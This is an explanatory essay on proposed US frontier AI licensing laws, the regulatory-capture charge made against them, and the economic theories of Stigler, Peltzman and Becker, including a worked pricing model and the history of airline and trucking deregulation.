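# Economic Theories of Regulatory Capture Applied to Frontier AI Licensing

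## What is frontier AI licensing, and why is it called regulatory capture?

Proposals for frontier AI licensing would require companies to get a government's permission to train, use or release the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary in 2026. Only a few companies train such models. Advocates of licensing compare them with aircraft and medicines, which reach the public only after official checks. Opponents reply that licensing systems tend to serve the firms already in the market, and they call this regulatory capture. In economics, the term means industry influence that turns a rule, or its enforcement, to the industry's benefit and against the public interest.

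On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a frontier AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that he suggested the government should have authority to block the training or release of a model. By then David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and used to be the White House's adviser on AI, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He said it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models now spreading through ordinary businesses.

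Sacks's reply makes one claim about costs and another about whose interests the law would serve. The cost claim is empirical. A fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one because it does not grow with output, but Sacks did not give the figures needed to work out how much more. The burden also depends on coverage, since a law affects small custom models only if its threshold is low enough to include them. Some safety advocates want it to be that low. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Sacks's objection becomes stronger as a law covers more of these models.

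Sacks still wants AI companies to be held accountable, and argued in September that product liability should discipline them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts impose liability after harm occurs, while an approval system applies beforehand. Amodei wants both, and writes that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from being sued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

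### Four kinds of rule

People on both sides use "licensing" for rules of very different force.

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report how it assesses catastrophic risks, what its tests found, and which safety incidents have happened. A regulator can fine the developer for failing to disclose or for making a false statement, but the rule gives the regulator no power over a model that the developer has honestly described as dangerous.

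Mandatory testing also requires the developer to produce the evidence, often with an outside evaluator. The findings may embarrass the developer or help a plaintiff later, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Requiring approval before release moves the decision to release a model from the developer to the state. The developer submits its test results and can't release the model until the regulator agrees. Scholars of drug regulation, including the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, call this approval regulation, a form of licensing in which the regulator decides whether to permit a product based on evidence from required tests. In the American drug system, the standard example, a manufacturer runs clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the results to decide whether to let the manufacturer sell the drug.

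A licence to train or operate covers the company or the activity. A developer would need one before starting a large training run, or to run frontier models at all, and the agency could withdraw it for bad conduct. Operators of nuclear power stations hold this kind of licence.

Strictly speaking, a licence is official permission that a company must have before it can train, operate or release a model. Disclosure and testing rules can be expensive to follow, but they are not licences because they don't require a company to get permission first.

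Several recent proposals fall between testing and approval because they would let the government block a model without requiring its consent to every release. If the agency is idle or overloaded, a model can still be released under these proposals, whereas approval regulation would keep it off the market. This matters for capture because a slow approval agency can ruin a newcomer with little cash even if no official intends it, while an agency that can only block releases is most likely to fail by not using that power.

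### From Altman's testimony to Amodei's five principles

The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed full licensing, in which a new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed a form of approval regulation, in which a model would have to pass tests before deployment, and audits by independent experts.

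The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework that September. It proposed an independent oversight body to run the licensing. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with the body, test their models before deployment and report adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture. The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, replaced the licensing body with an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, but would still bar developers from deploying a model unless they took part.

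Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June 2026, would require frontier developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and regular risk reports, use at least one independent evaluator, and keep a security programme for model weights. The government could "block or deter" deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with civil penalties that scale with global revenue and rise for repeat offenders. The risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

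The coverage threshold has two parts. The company must have trained the model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which people count the computation used in training). It must also either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development:

covered = (compute > 10²⁵ FLOP) and (AI revenue > $500 million or AI R&D spending > $1 billion)

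The spending test covers a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet. The thresholds exclude a start-up that earns $100 million and spends $600 million, regardless of what it trains, and a firm that adapts a small model for its own customers. If a statute kept these thresholds, most of the companies Sacks has in mind would have no obligations under it.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay by Amodei that accompanied Anthropic's framework, bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could evaluate AI models, and the power to block releases would need protection against political favouritism. Aviation regulation is stricter than the proposal, because an airliner may not carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design, whereas the framework would allow a model's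 release unless the government intervened.

The House of Representatives took a milder approach. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft that would have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later the sponsors had narrowed it and turned the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to third-party audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more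 than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The scheme's duties increase with the size of the developer. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue, would have to file transparency and incident reports. Larger developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register. A top tier of roughly five companies would also have to retain a verification organisation for continuing assessment, and that organisation, not the developer, would hold the licence.

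In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms reported by Reuters. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should hold or who should run the safety tests.

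Amodei's November essay goes further than his company's June framework. Under its five principles for legislation, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access like an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally. In June Anthropic had asked for a power to stop deployment, but VandeHei and Allen report that the November plan also covers training and includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,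 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

| Proposal | Kinds of rule it contains | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Testing, approval before release, licence to operate | Testimony only |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Disclosure, testing, licence from an oversight body | Framework, not enacted |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Disclosure, independent evaluation, power to block release | Company proposal |
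| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audits, registration, licensed verifiers | House bill, not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block release; testing in dispute | Stalled in negotiation |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, mandated wait, power to block training or release | Essay |

### What is law now

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but it does have state transparency statutes. California enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026; Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three. Under the California statute, which is typical, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that does both can release a model without state approval. The European Union's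 AI Act goes further by making testing mandatory. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk and requires the developer to evaluate it, but the developer doesn't need official approval to release it.

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new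 AI models.

This clause limits how section 3 can be read, so an agency cannot treat the voluntary framework as legal grounds for a compulsory one. That is narrower than an explicit prohibition on licensing, which is how The Washington Times (2026) described the clause. Congress could still pass a licensing statute, and a later president could revoke the order.

The Senate draft, the only one of the bills that would clearly give the federal government a power to block, has stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said at the end of September that talks were at a standstill, and any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In September, Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Hawley's safety bill had no votes scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy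 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, so they will take over the committee chairs in January 2027 and write the next draft. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate majority, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in late November (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Congress had passed nothing by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, according to VandeHei and Allen.

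### What counts as capture

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defines capture in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from taxes to monetary policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture in terms of the public interest. They consider regulation captured when an industry, by intent and action, repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own.

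Carpenter turns this into a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry pursued the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

A firm's support for a rule does not fully satisfy any of these requirements. Suppose *r\** is the rule a disinterested legislature would choose and *r* is the rule it passes. A leading developer has a commercial reason to support *r* whenever *r* would raise its profit. The charge of capture is that *r* differs from *r\**, that the difference favours the industry, and that the industry brought it about. A developer can profit a great deal even when *r* and *r\** are the same. If models that can find flaws in every major operating system need outside testing, then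 any advantage Anthropic gains because it can easily pay for the tests is a side effect of a good rule. But if a much cheaper test would protect the public equally well and Anthropic lobbied for the expensive one, Sacks's charge has some merit.

As of December 2026 there is also no federal rule to examine. Sacks's charge is therefore a forecast of what a law along Amodei's lines would do, and its critics and defenders have to argue from economic theory, other licensed industries and the details of the drafts. It may be right. The leading developers have a profit motive, which is a reason to read their drafts with suspicion.

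A developer's sincerity does not rule out regulatory capture. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture and presents that advocacy as putting caution before profit. He may well mean it. Yet a company that honestly believes its own safety methods are the best available will press for a law that requires them, and such a law can still be worse for the public than one that leaves the choice of methods open. Judging developers' motives from their changing positions would take a longer record than one essay.

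Sacks's complaint describes only entry-barrier capture, in which an industry makes rules stricter to keep rivals out and earn a rent, the profit above what a firm would earn under open competition. In weak-rule capture, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, the industry removes or weakens the rules that would bind it, or prevents their enforcement. The remedies conflict because someone who fears entry barriers will want fewer duties and higher thresholds, the same changes that a company seeking weak rules would request.

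The June executive order shows how the softer kind might look. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, though the May draft ruled out compulsory licensing. The final order shortened the period for government review. The Washington Times reported that opposition to the draft had been attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, while OpenAI was said to have supported the order.

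This is fair evidence of influence and of a changed rule, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The industry reportedly objected that a longer window could delay products and keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, and the public has some stake in that testing. The industry was also reportedly divided, so it is not obvious whose interest the shorter window served. Sacks's reported part in softening the order does not refute what he wrote in November about fixed costs, but it puts him on the side that critics of weak rules would want to question.

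Those critics come largely from the left, and they distrust Amodei as much as Sacks does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

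One statute could contain both kinds of capture. The Senate draft combines a power to block releases, which might burden newcomers, with an override of state AI laws, which might free the leading developers from stricter duties in California or New York. Whether the override would favor those developers depends largely on how strong the federal rule is compared with the state rules it displaces. Anthropic argues that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. That condition guards against a weak federal law, but it also uses a leading developer's framework as the standard for judging the law's strength.

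## What do Stigler and Peltzman say regulation does?

Before 1971, most economists thought well-meaning governments wrote regulations to correct market failures, such as monopoly, pollution, or buyers being unable to judge what they were buying. The Chicago economist George Stigler doubted this. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace his doubts to an earlier study of electricity companies, in which he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation lowered consumer prices. This raised the question of why regulations lasted if they did not achieve their purpose.

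Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory would explain them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though almost all serious writing on capture since then cites it.

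### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce. A state can tax people and forbid them to do things, and no company may lawfully do either. An industry that can get the state to use this power on its behalf can benefit in four ways.

Stigler describes four things an industry can ask of the state. The first is a subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments that American airlines received up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. The second is a barrier to new rivals. The third is action against substitutes for its product and in favour of complements, so butter producers want margarine suppressed, and airlines want public money for airports. The fourth is price-fixing. Stigler thought that even an industry with control of entry would often want price-fixing, because its existing firms still compete with each other. A trucking company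 with a single licence could go on adding trucks, so limiting the number of licences would not by itself keep freight rates high.

Powerful industries usually don't ask for cash, though it looks like the most convenient of these favours. Stigler explained why with the oil import quotas of his day. The quotas raised what Americans paid for petroleum products by about $5 billion a year. In his illustration, $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, at half the cost to the public. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with anyone who built a new refinery, whereas the quotas protected the refiners already in business. From cases like this, Stigler hypothesised that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. He added that regulators often slow the growth of the new firms they do admit. For example, new savings and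 loan companies could not attract depositors by paying more than the going local rate.

The import quotas cost roughly 200 million Americans $5 billion a year, or about $25 each, which was too little to justify learning how the quotas worked and finding other people to fight them with. Elections don't help much either. A traveller can choose the train by buying a ticket, but a voter has to choose one representative for every issue at once, including many the voter knows nothing about. The refiners knew exactly what the quotas were worth to them. An organised industry can also deliver the votes and resources that political parties need. In Stigler's example, a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund a more obliging successor.

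Firms in an industry also struggle to organise, because each gains from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. This free-rider problem should be less severe when there are few firms. Stigler therefore supposed that a more concentrated industry can put more into a campaign for legislation, though he called this only a plausible conjecture.

Stigler also thought that politics would stop an industry from getting everything a cartel would choose. Small firms have more influence in a legislature than in a market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Official procedure is also slow and expensive, and outsiders can influence decisions. Small communities, for example, got television channels that revenue-maximising broadcasters would have put elsewhere. People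 who cite Stigler for the view that big firms simply write the rules tend to omit these limits.

### Trucks and barbers

Stigler offered two statistical tests. The first concerned trucks, which in the early 1930s were beginning to take freight from the railways. Every state limited their size and weight. Stigler asked whether the limits followed the interests of the groups with something at stake, and fitted this equation across the states:

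weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

Stigler expected all three effects to be positive. Farmers wanted heavy trucks and had political power. Railways lost business to trucks mainly on short journeys, so they had less reason to oppose trucks in states where rail freight travelled a long way. The public would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads could bear them.

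For four-wheeled trucks in 48 states, the results matched Stigler's expectations, and the three variables together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits (R² = 0.50). Each extra hundred miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheeled trucks, the variables accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically distinguishable from zero (t = 1.15), although Stigler described all three variables as statistically significant.

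This correlation may not show that the railways shaped the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, which they take from Daniel Carpenter. Rail hauls are long where people live far apart, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same correlation. The regression also includes a public-interest variable, road quality, which helps explain the limits for smaller trucks. It is harder to find a road or safety reason for a rule in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, where it was not competing with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

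Even on Stigler's reading, the truckers' competitors, rather than the truckers themselves, acquired these limits. The case is therefore stronger evidence that organised interests shape rules than that an industry obtains its own regulation.

Stigler's other test concerned occupational licences, which do restrict entry, since practising without one is a crime. For eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, he recorded the year each state first regulated entry. He expected earlier dates where the occupation was larger, because it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, because they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but several of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. The two variables accounted for about a third of the variation in dates for veterinarians and almost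 none for embalmers.

Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust" and blamed the data. He had measured the characteristics of barbers in 1930, for instance, although 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910. But the public-interest explanation also fits the results. If licences protect customers who can't judge quality, states would have the most reason to introduce them in large cities and for occupations that many people use.

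He then compared licensed with unlicensed professions in 1960. The licensed ones had higher average incomes, $8,741 against $5,768, which is consistent with the theory that professions seek licensing because they expect to gain from it. It is equally consistent with the theory that licensing raises incomes, and Stigler dealt with this by assuming that the licensed professions had earned more before they were licensed. Two other patterns are more useful for thinking about AI. Members of licensed professions less often worked for businesses, which would have had a reason to oppose paying more for them. Professions with national markets, such as engineering and college teaching, were at most partially licensed, because employers could recruit from states without licensing.

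This is thin evidence for a general theory of regulation. Coglianese, in an essay for ProMarket, describes Stigler's regressions as the most basic kind, with no robustness checks. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research cited for it. Stigler's lasting contribution was to ask who gains from regulation and who is organised, but his regressions do not establish how often the answer is the industry.

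### Peltzman's regulator

In Stigler's account, regulation benefits the industry and harms everyone else, though the industry faces some obstacles. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned this argument into a model of a regulator who wants political support and can get it from both the industry and its customers. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise the result, such a regulator will not give the industry everything it wants.

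Let *p* be the price of the industry's product and π the industry's profit. The regulator's support is

M(p, π)

Support falls as the price rises, because customers resent paying more, and rises with profit, because a grateful industry provides money and votes. In symbols, M_p < 0 and M_π > 0, where the subscript shows which variable is changing. The regulator cannot choose price and profit separately, since profit depends on price:

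π = f(p)

Profit is zero at the competitive price, which just covers cost. As the price rises, profit grows until the price reaches the level a monopolist would choose, and then falls because too many customers stop buying.

Now suppose the regulator allows the price to go up by one dollar. Angry customers change the regulator's support by M_p, a loss. The industry's profit changes by f_p, the slope of the profit curve, and each dollar of profit brings in M_π of support. The regulator should keep raising the price as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and stop when the two cancel:

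M_p + M_π f_p = 0

Rearranging gives f_p = −M_p / M_π, which is positive because M_p is negative and M_π is positive. The regulator therefore stops raising the price while profit is still rising. At the monopoly price the profit curve is flat and f_p is zero, so the chosen price must be lower. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys every customer, so a regulator who gives customers any weight will stop short of that price.

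The price will also be above the competitive level if the first dollar of profit wins the regulator more support than it loses. Otherwise, the regulator leaves the price at cost. Peltzman's result, a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, therefore depends on both groups having enough political weight to influence the regulator.

A small example shows how much can turn on that weight. Suppose that demand is q = 100 − p and each unit costs 20 to produce. Consumer surplus (CS) is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Let the regulator put a weight *w* on profit and 1 − *w* on consumer surplus:

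π = (p − 20)(100 − p)

CS = ½(100 − p)²

M = wπ + (1 − w)CS

Setting the derivative of M with respect to price to zero gives

w(120 − 2p) − (1 − w)(100 − p) = 0

p = (220w − 100) / (3w − 1)

| Weight on profit, *w* | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI or for most other industries. With equal weights, the price equals cost and the industry earns no profit. If the weight on profit is below 0.5, the regulator would prefer a price below cost, but firms would leave the market, so the price stays at 20. A weight of 1 is Stigler's theory in its crudest form, in which only the industry counts and it gets the full monopoly price.

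An industry can do well without fully controlling its regulator. In the middle row, a modest tilt towards the industry, from 0.5 to 0.6, moves the price halfway to the monopoly level and gives the industry three-quarters of the profit a monopoly would earn.

The table also shows why it is politically harder to give an industry the last part of a monopoly profit. When the price rises from 20 to 40, the industry gains 1,200 and consumers lose 1,400, about $1.17 for every dollar the industry gains. When it rises from 40 to 60, the industry gains another 400 and consumers lose another 1,000, or $2.50 for every dollar. The difference between the losses and the gains is what economists call deadweight loss, value that nobody gets because the high price prevents purchases worth more than they cost to supply.

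In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) made this waste central to the theory. He described politics as a contest between groups seeking subsidies and groups trying to avoid paying for them. As waste rises, the people who pay lose more for each dollar the winners receive, so they have more reason to resist, and the winners have less to gain. Wasteful favours can still pass if the losers can't organise. If two rules would benefit an industry equally, the less wasteful one should meet less opposition.

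Becker thought this could reconcile the two accounts of regulation. A rule that corrects a real market failure produces gains larger than its losses, so its beneficiaries should find it easier to exert more pressure than its opponents. Competition for political favour can therefore produce good rules as well as bad ones, even without a benevolent planner. But pressure also depends on how efficiently each group can organise, so a large group with a great deal to lose can still have little influence.

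### Why did airlines and truckers lose their protection?

Soon after Stigler and Peltzman wrote, Congress began to dismantle the regulation that best fit their theories. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which airlines could fly which routes, and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. The Interstate Commerce Commission had regulated trucking in a similar way. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and had opened trucking to much freer competition by 1980. *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, observes that if incumbents obtain entry barriers because they are organised and their customers are not, it is far from clear how they lost them.

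Peltzman accepted this as a fair test. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), he set out to judge the theory's academic success by what had happened to regulatory institutions since. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, takes from that paper the standard that a robust economic theory of regulation should also be able to explain deregulation.

Peltzman's model allows for this. In the middle row of the table, if the cost of each unit rose from 20 to 40 while the weights stayed the same, the regulator would raise the price from 40 to 55. Customers would bear most of the increase, but the industry would bear some. Its profit would fall from 1,200 to 675, and it might spend less to protect the smaller profit. If costs instead stayed the same but consumers became slightly more important to politicians, so that *w* fell from 0.6 back to 0.5, the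 price would fall to cost and the industry would lose its protection.

Railways seem to fit the case of vanishing profit. In an essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working on transport reform in the Nixon White House in 1970–71, just after the Penn Central, the country's largest railway by revenue, had filed for bankruptcy. Regulated prices had once made some traffic profitable enough to support unprofitable services, but that profit had disappeared. The railways stood to gain from more competition. Yet neither they nor the businesses that shipped freight were lobbying for it at the time, which is hard to explain with a theory built on self-interest.

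Airlines were divided over deregulation. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, most of the industry opposed it until September 1976, when United Airlines blamed the CAB for its instability and announced that it did not fear competition. Continental and Airwest had joined United by June 1977. FEE admits the reasons for the change are uncertain, but the split still shows that "the industry" may be the wrong unit of analysis.

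Trucking is the difficult case. Peltzman recounts that truckers and their unionised drivers were the main beneficiaries of freight regulation and lobbied hard to keep it. One day Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, summoned everyone involved in the Nixon reform project to the West Wing. Ford told them that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union in their district, that the members were frightened, and that the initiative had to be dropped. It was. As president, in 1975, Ford made transport deregulation his economic council's highest priority and wanted a bill within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 agenda.

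Peltzman's explanation is "same man, different times". Inflation had made it politically valuable to point to falling prices, and the government was paying billions to keep the bankrupt railways running. In the model, this is a fall in *w*, which is plausible, but nobody in 1971 had measured *w* and forecast that it would fall. If one can infer the weights only from the result, the model will fit whether protection survives or is repealed. O'Reilly's *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* argues that the economic theory explains the deregulation of air cargo and railways, where the affected industries wanted it, but not that of passenger airlines or trucking.

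Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, whose history of the period McDonnell summarises, give ideas and officials a larger role. In their account, the industries had captured the agencies, and politicians then used public hearings to embarrass the regulators over it. Economists supplied the analysis, and reformers took charge of the agencies, as Alfred Kahn did at the CAB. The truckers' defeat is a very clear counterexample to Stigler's strong claim, because they were organised and had a lot to lose, yet they lost to a public that was unorganised and paid little attention until the hearings.

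### Rules that industry fought

The theory also doesn't easily explain how regulation begins. In the 1970s the United States created many environmental, health and safety rules, which the affected industries mostly opposed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman conceding that capture fits trucking and occupational licences, but that this "social regulation" raised problems that Stigler's qualifier "as a rule" could not easily cover.

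The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for the Obama administration, is harsher. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he calls Stigler's general claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale", and lists rules from his time in government. One required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, despite strenuous opposition from manufacturers. Sunstein is defending his own work, and neither his list nor Stigler's is a random sample of regulations. Sunstein's list does show that industries sometimes fail to block expensive rules, but neither man counted how often.

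Carpenter's example is closer to a frontier licence because it concerns product approval. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the cost of entering the pharmaceutical industry, and established manufacturers stood to gain most from that. Yet they fought both laws "tooth and nail". They may have misjudged their interests, or they may have valued a barrier against newcomers less than the freedom to sell drugs without seeking approval. In either case, it would be wrong to infer from the laws' effect that they were passed at the manufacturers' request.

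Peltzman responds by separating the creation of a regulatory system from its operation. Industries often resist new regulation, he writes, but once it exists they usually have a prominent part in what the agency does. The law professor Richard Epstein attributes this pattern to shifts in public attention. When an issue is notorious enough, public pressure overwhelms even a well-organised industry and produces a big new law. Once the public's attention moves elsewhere, the industry pursues small amendments that few people notice. This theory is more modest than Stigler's, and better. It helps little in predicting whether Congress will pass a licensing law, but more in predicting what may happen to the law ten years later.

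### What would the theories predict for a frontier licence?

How likely capture is depends heavily on which of the two families a frontier licence belongs to, and it has features of both. It would decide who may enter a market, as the old trucking certificate did, but its stated purpose is to protect people from harm, as a drug law's is. Conversable Economist finds it plausible that the chances of capture grow over time where government sets prices and conditions of entry. A frontier licence would set conditions of entry for the sake of safety, so neither the record of the CAB nor Sunstein's list of safety rules settles what to expect.

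Peltzman's model can describe such a licence with one addition. Read *p* as the price customers pay when the licence has a given strictness, since a stricter licence leaves fewer competitors and higher prices. Now let the regulator's support also depend on the risk to the public, *r*, which a stricter licence is supposed to reduce:

M_p + M_π f_p + M_r r_p = 0

The new term is positive because more risk reduces support for the regulator (M_r < 0) and strictness lowers the risk (r_p < 0). It pushes the regulator towards a stricter licence and a higher price even if the industry has no influence. If people are frightened enough, the regulator will make the licence stricter than the level that maximises the industry's profits, and f_p turns negative. The last increase in strictness would then reduce those profits, so the industry would have reason to fight it, as the car manufacturers fought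 the cameras.

High prices and few competitors after a licensing law would therefore be weak evidence of capture. The evidence has to come from details that safety cannot explain, such as the lower load limit Texas set for trucks serving two or more railway stations.

The leading developers are few, they know what a rule would be worth to them, and each has enough at stake to lobby alone if the others won't pay. On Stigler's reasoning, they should have a lot of influence over regulation. But the licensed professions he studied did best against customers who were scattered and unaware. Developers sell to scattered individuals and also to large companies with their own lobbyists, and the technology investors who oppose licensing are wealthy and outspoken. Of the groups whose interests conflict with the developers', the least organised is companies that don't exist yet. On safety, the unorganised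 group is the general public, which would bear most of the harm from a weak rule. Stigler's theory therefore predicts both entry barriers against newcomers and weak enforcement against the leading developers.

If the licence keeps out capable rivals, customers pay higher prices and the would-be rivals lose the chance to compete. The licensed developers could still gain less than the critics suppose. An entry licence alone would not stop one of them from adding computing capacity and taking customers from the others, just as a licensed trucker could add trucks. A legal limit on the pace of development might come closer to preventing this. In Peltzman's model, the gain also depends on how far prices already exceed cost. If the few existing developers already charge well above cost, the unregulated price may be close to the one a support-seeking regulator would choose, leaving little to gain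 by raising it. Protection would be worth much more to them if they compete fiercely and prices are near cost.

A state also cannot protect one part of a larger market, which is why Stigler's engineers lacked full licensing. An American AI licence is worth little to its holders if customers can switch to a foreign model, or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that wanted protection should care a great deal about bringing those models under the law, but so should a regulator worried about models without safeguards. Support for covering them should therefore be easy to find, but it would be hard to tell whether the motive was protection or safety.

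AI developers may be divided over a rule because it can burden some of them much more than others. A company that already runs expensive safety tests would lose little if the law required them. A company that releases its models' parameters could not easily withdraw a model after losing permission. A waiting period might help the leading developer and hurt a close follower, or do the reverse if it gave the follower time to catch up. United's break with the other airlines suggests that such differences can matter more than a common interest in keeping newcomers out.

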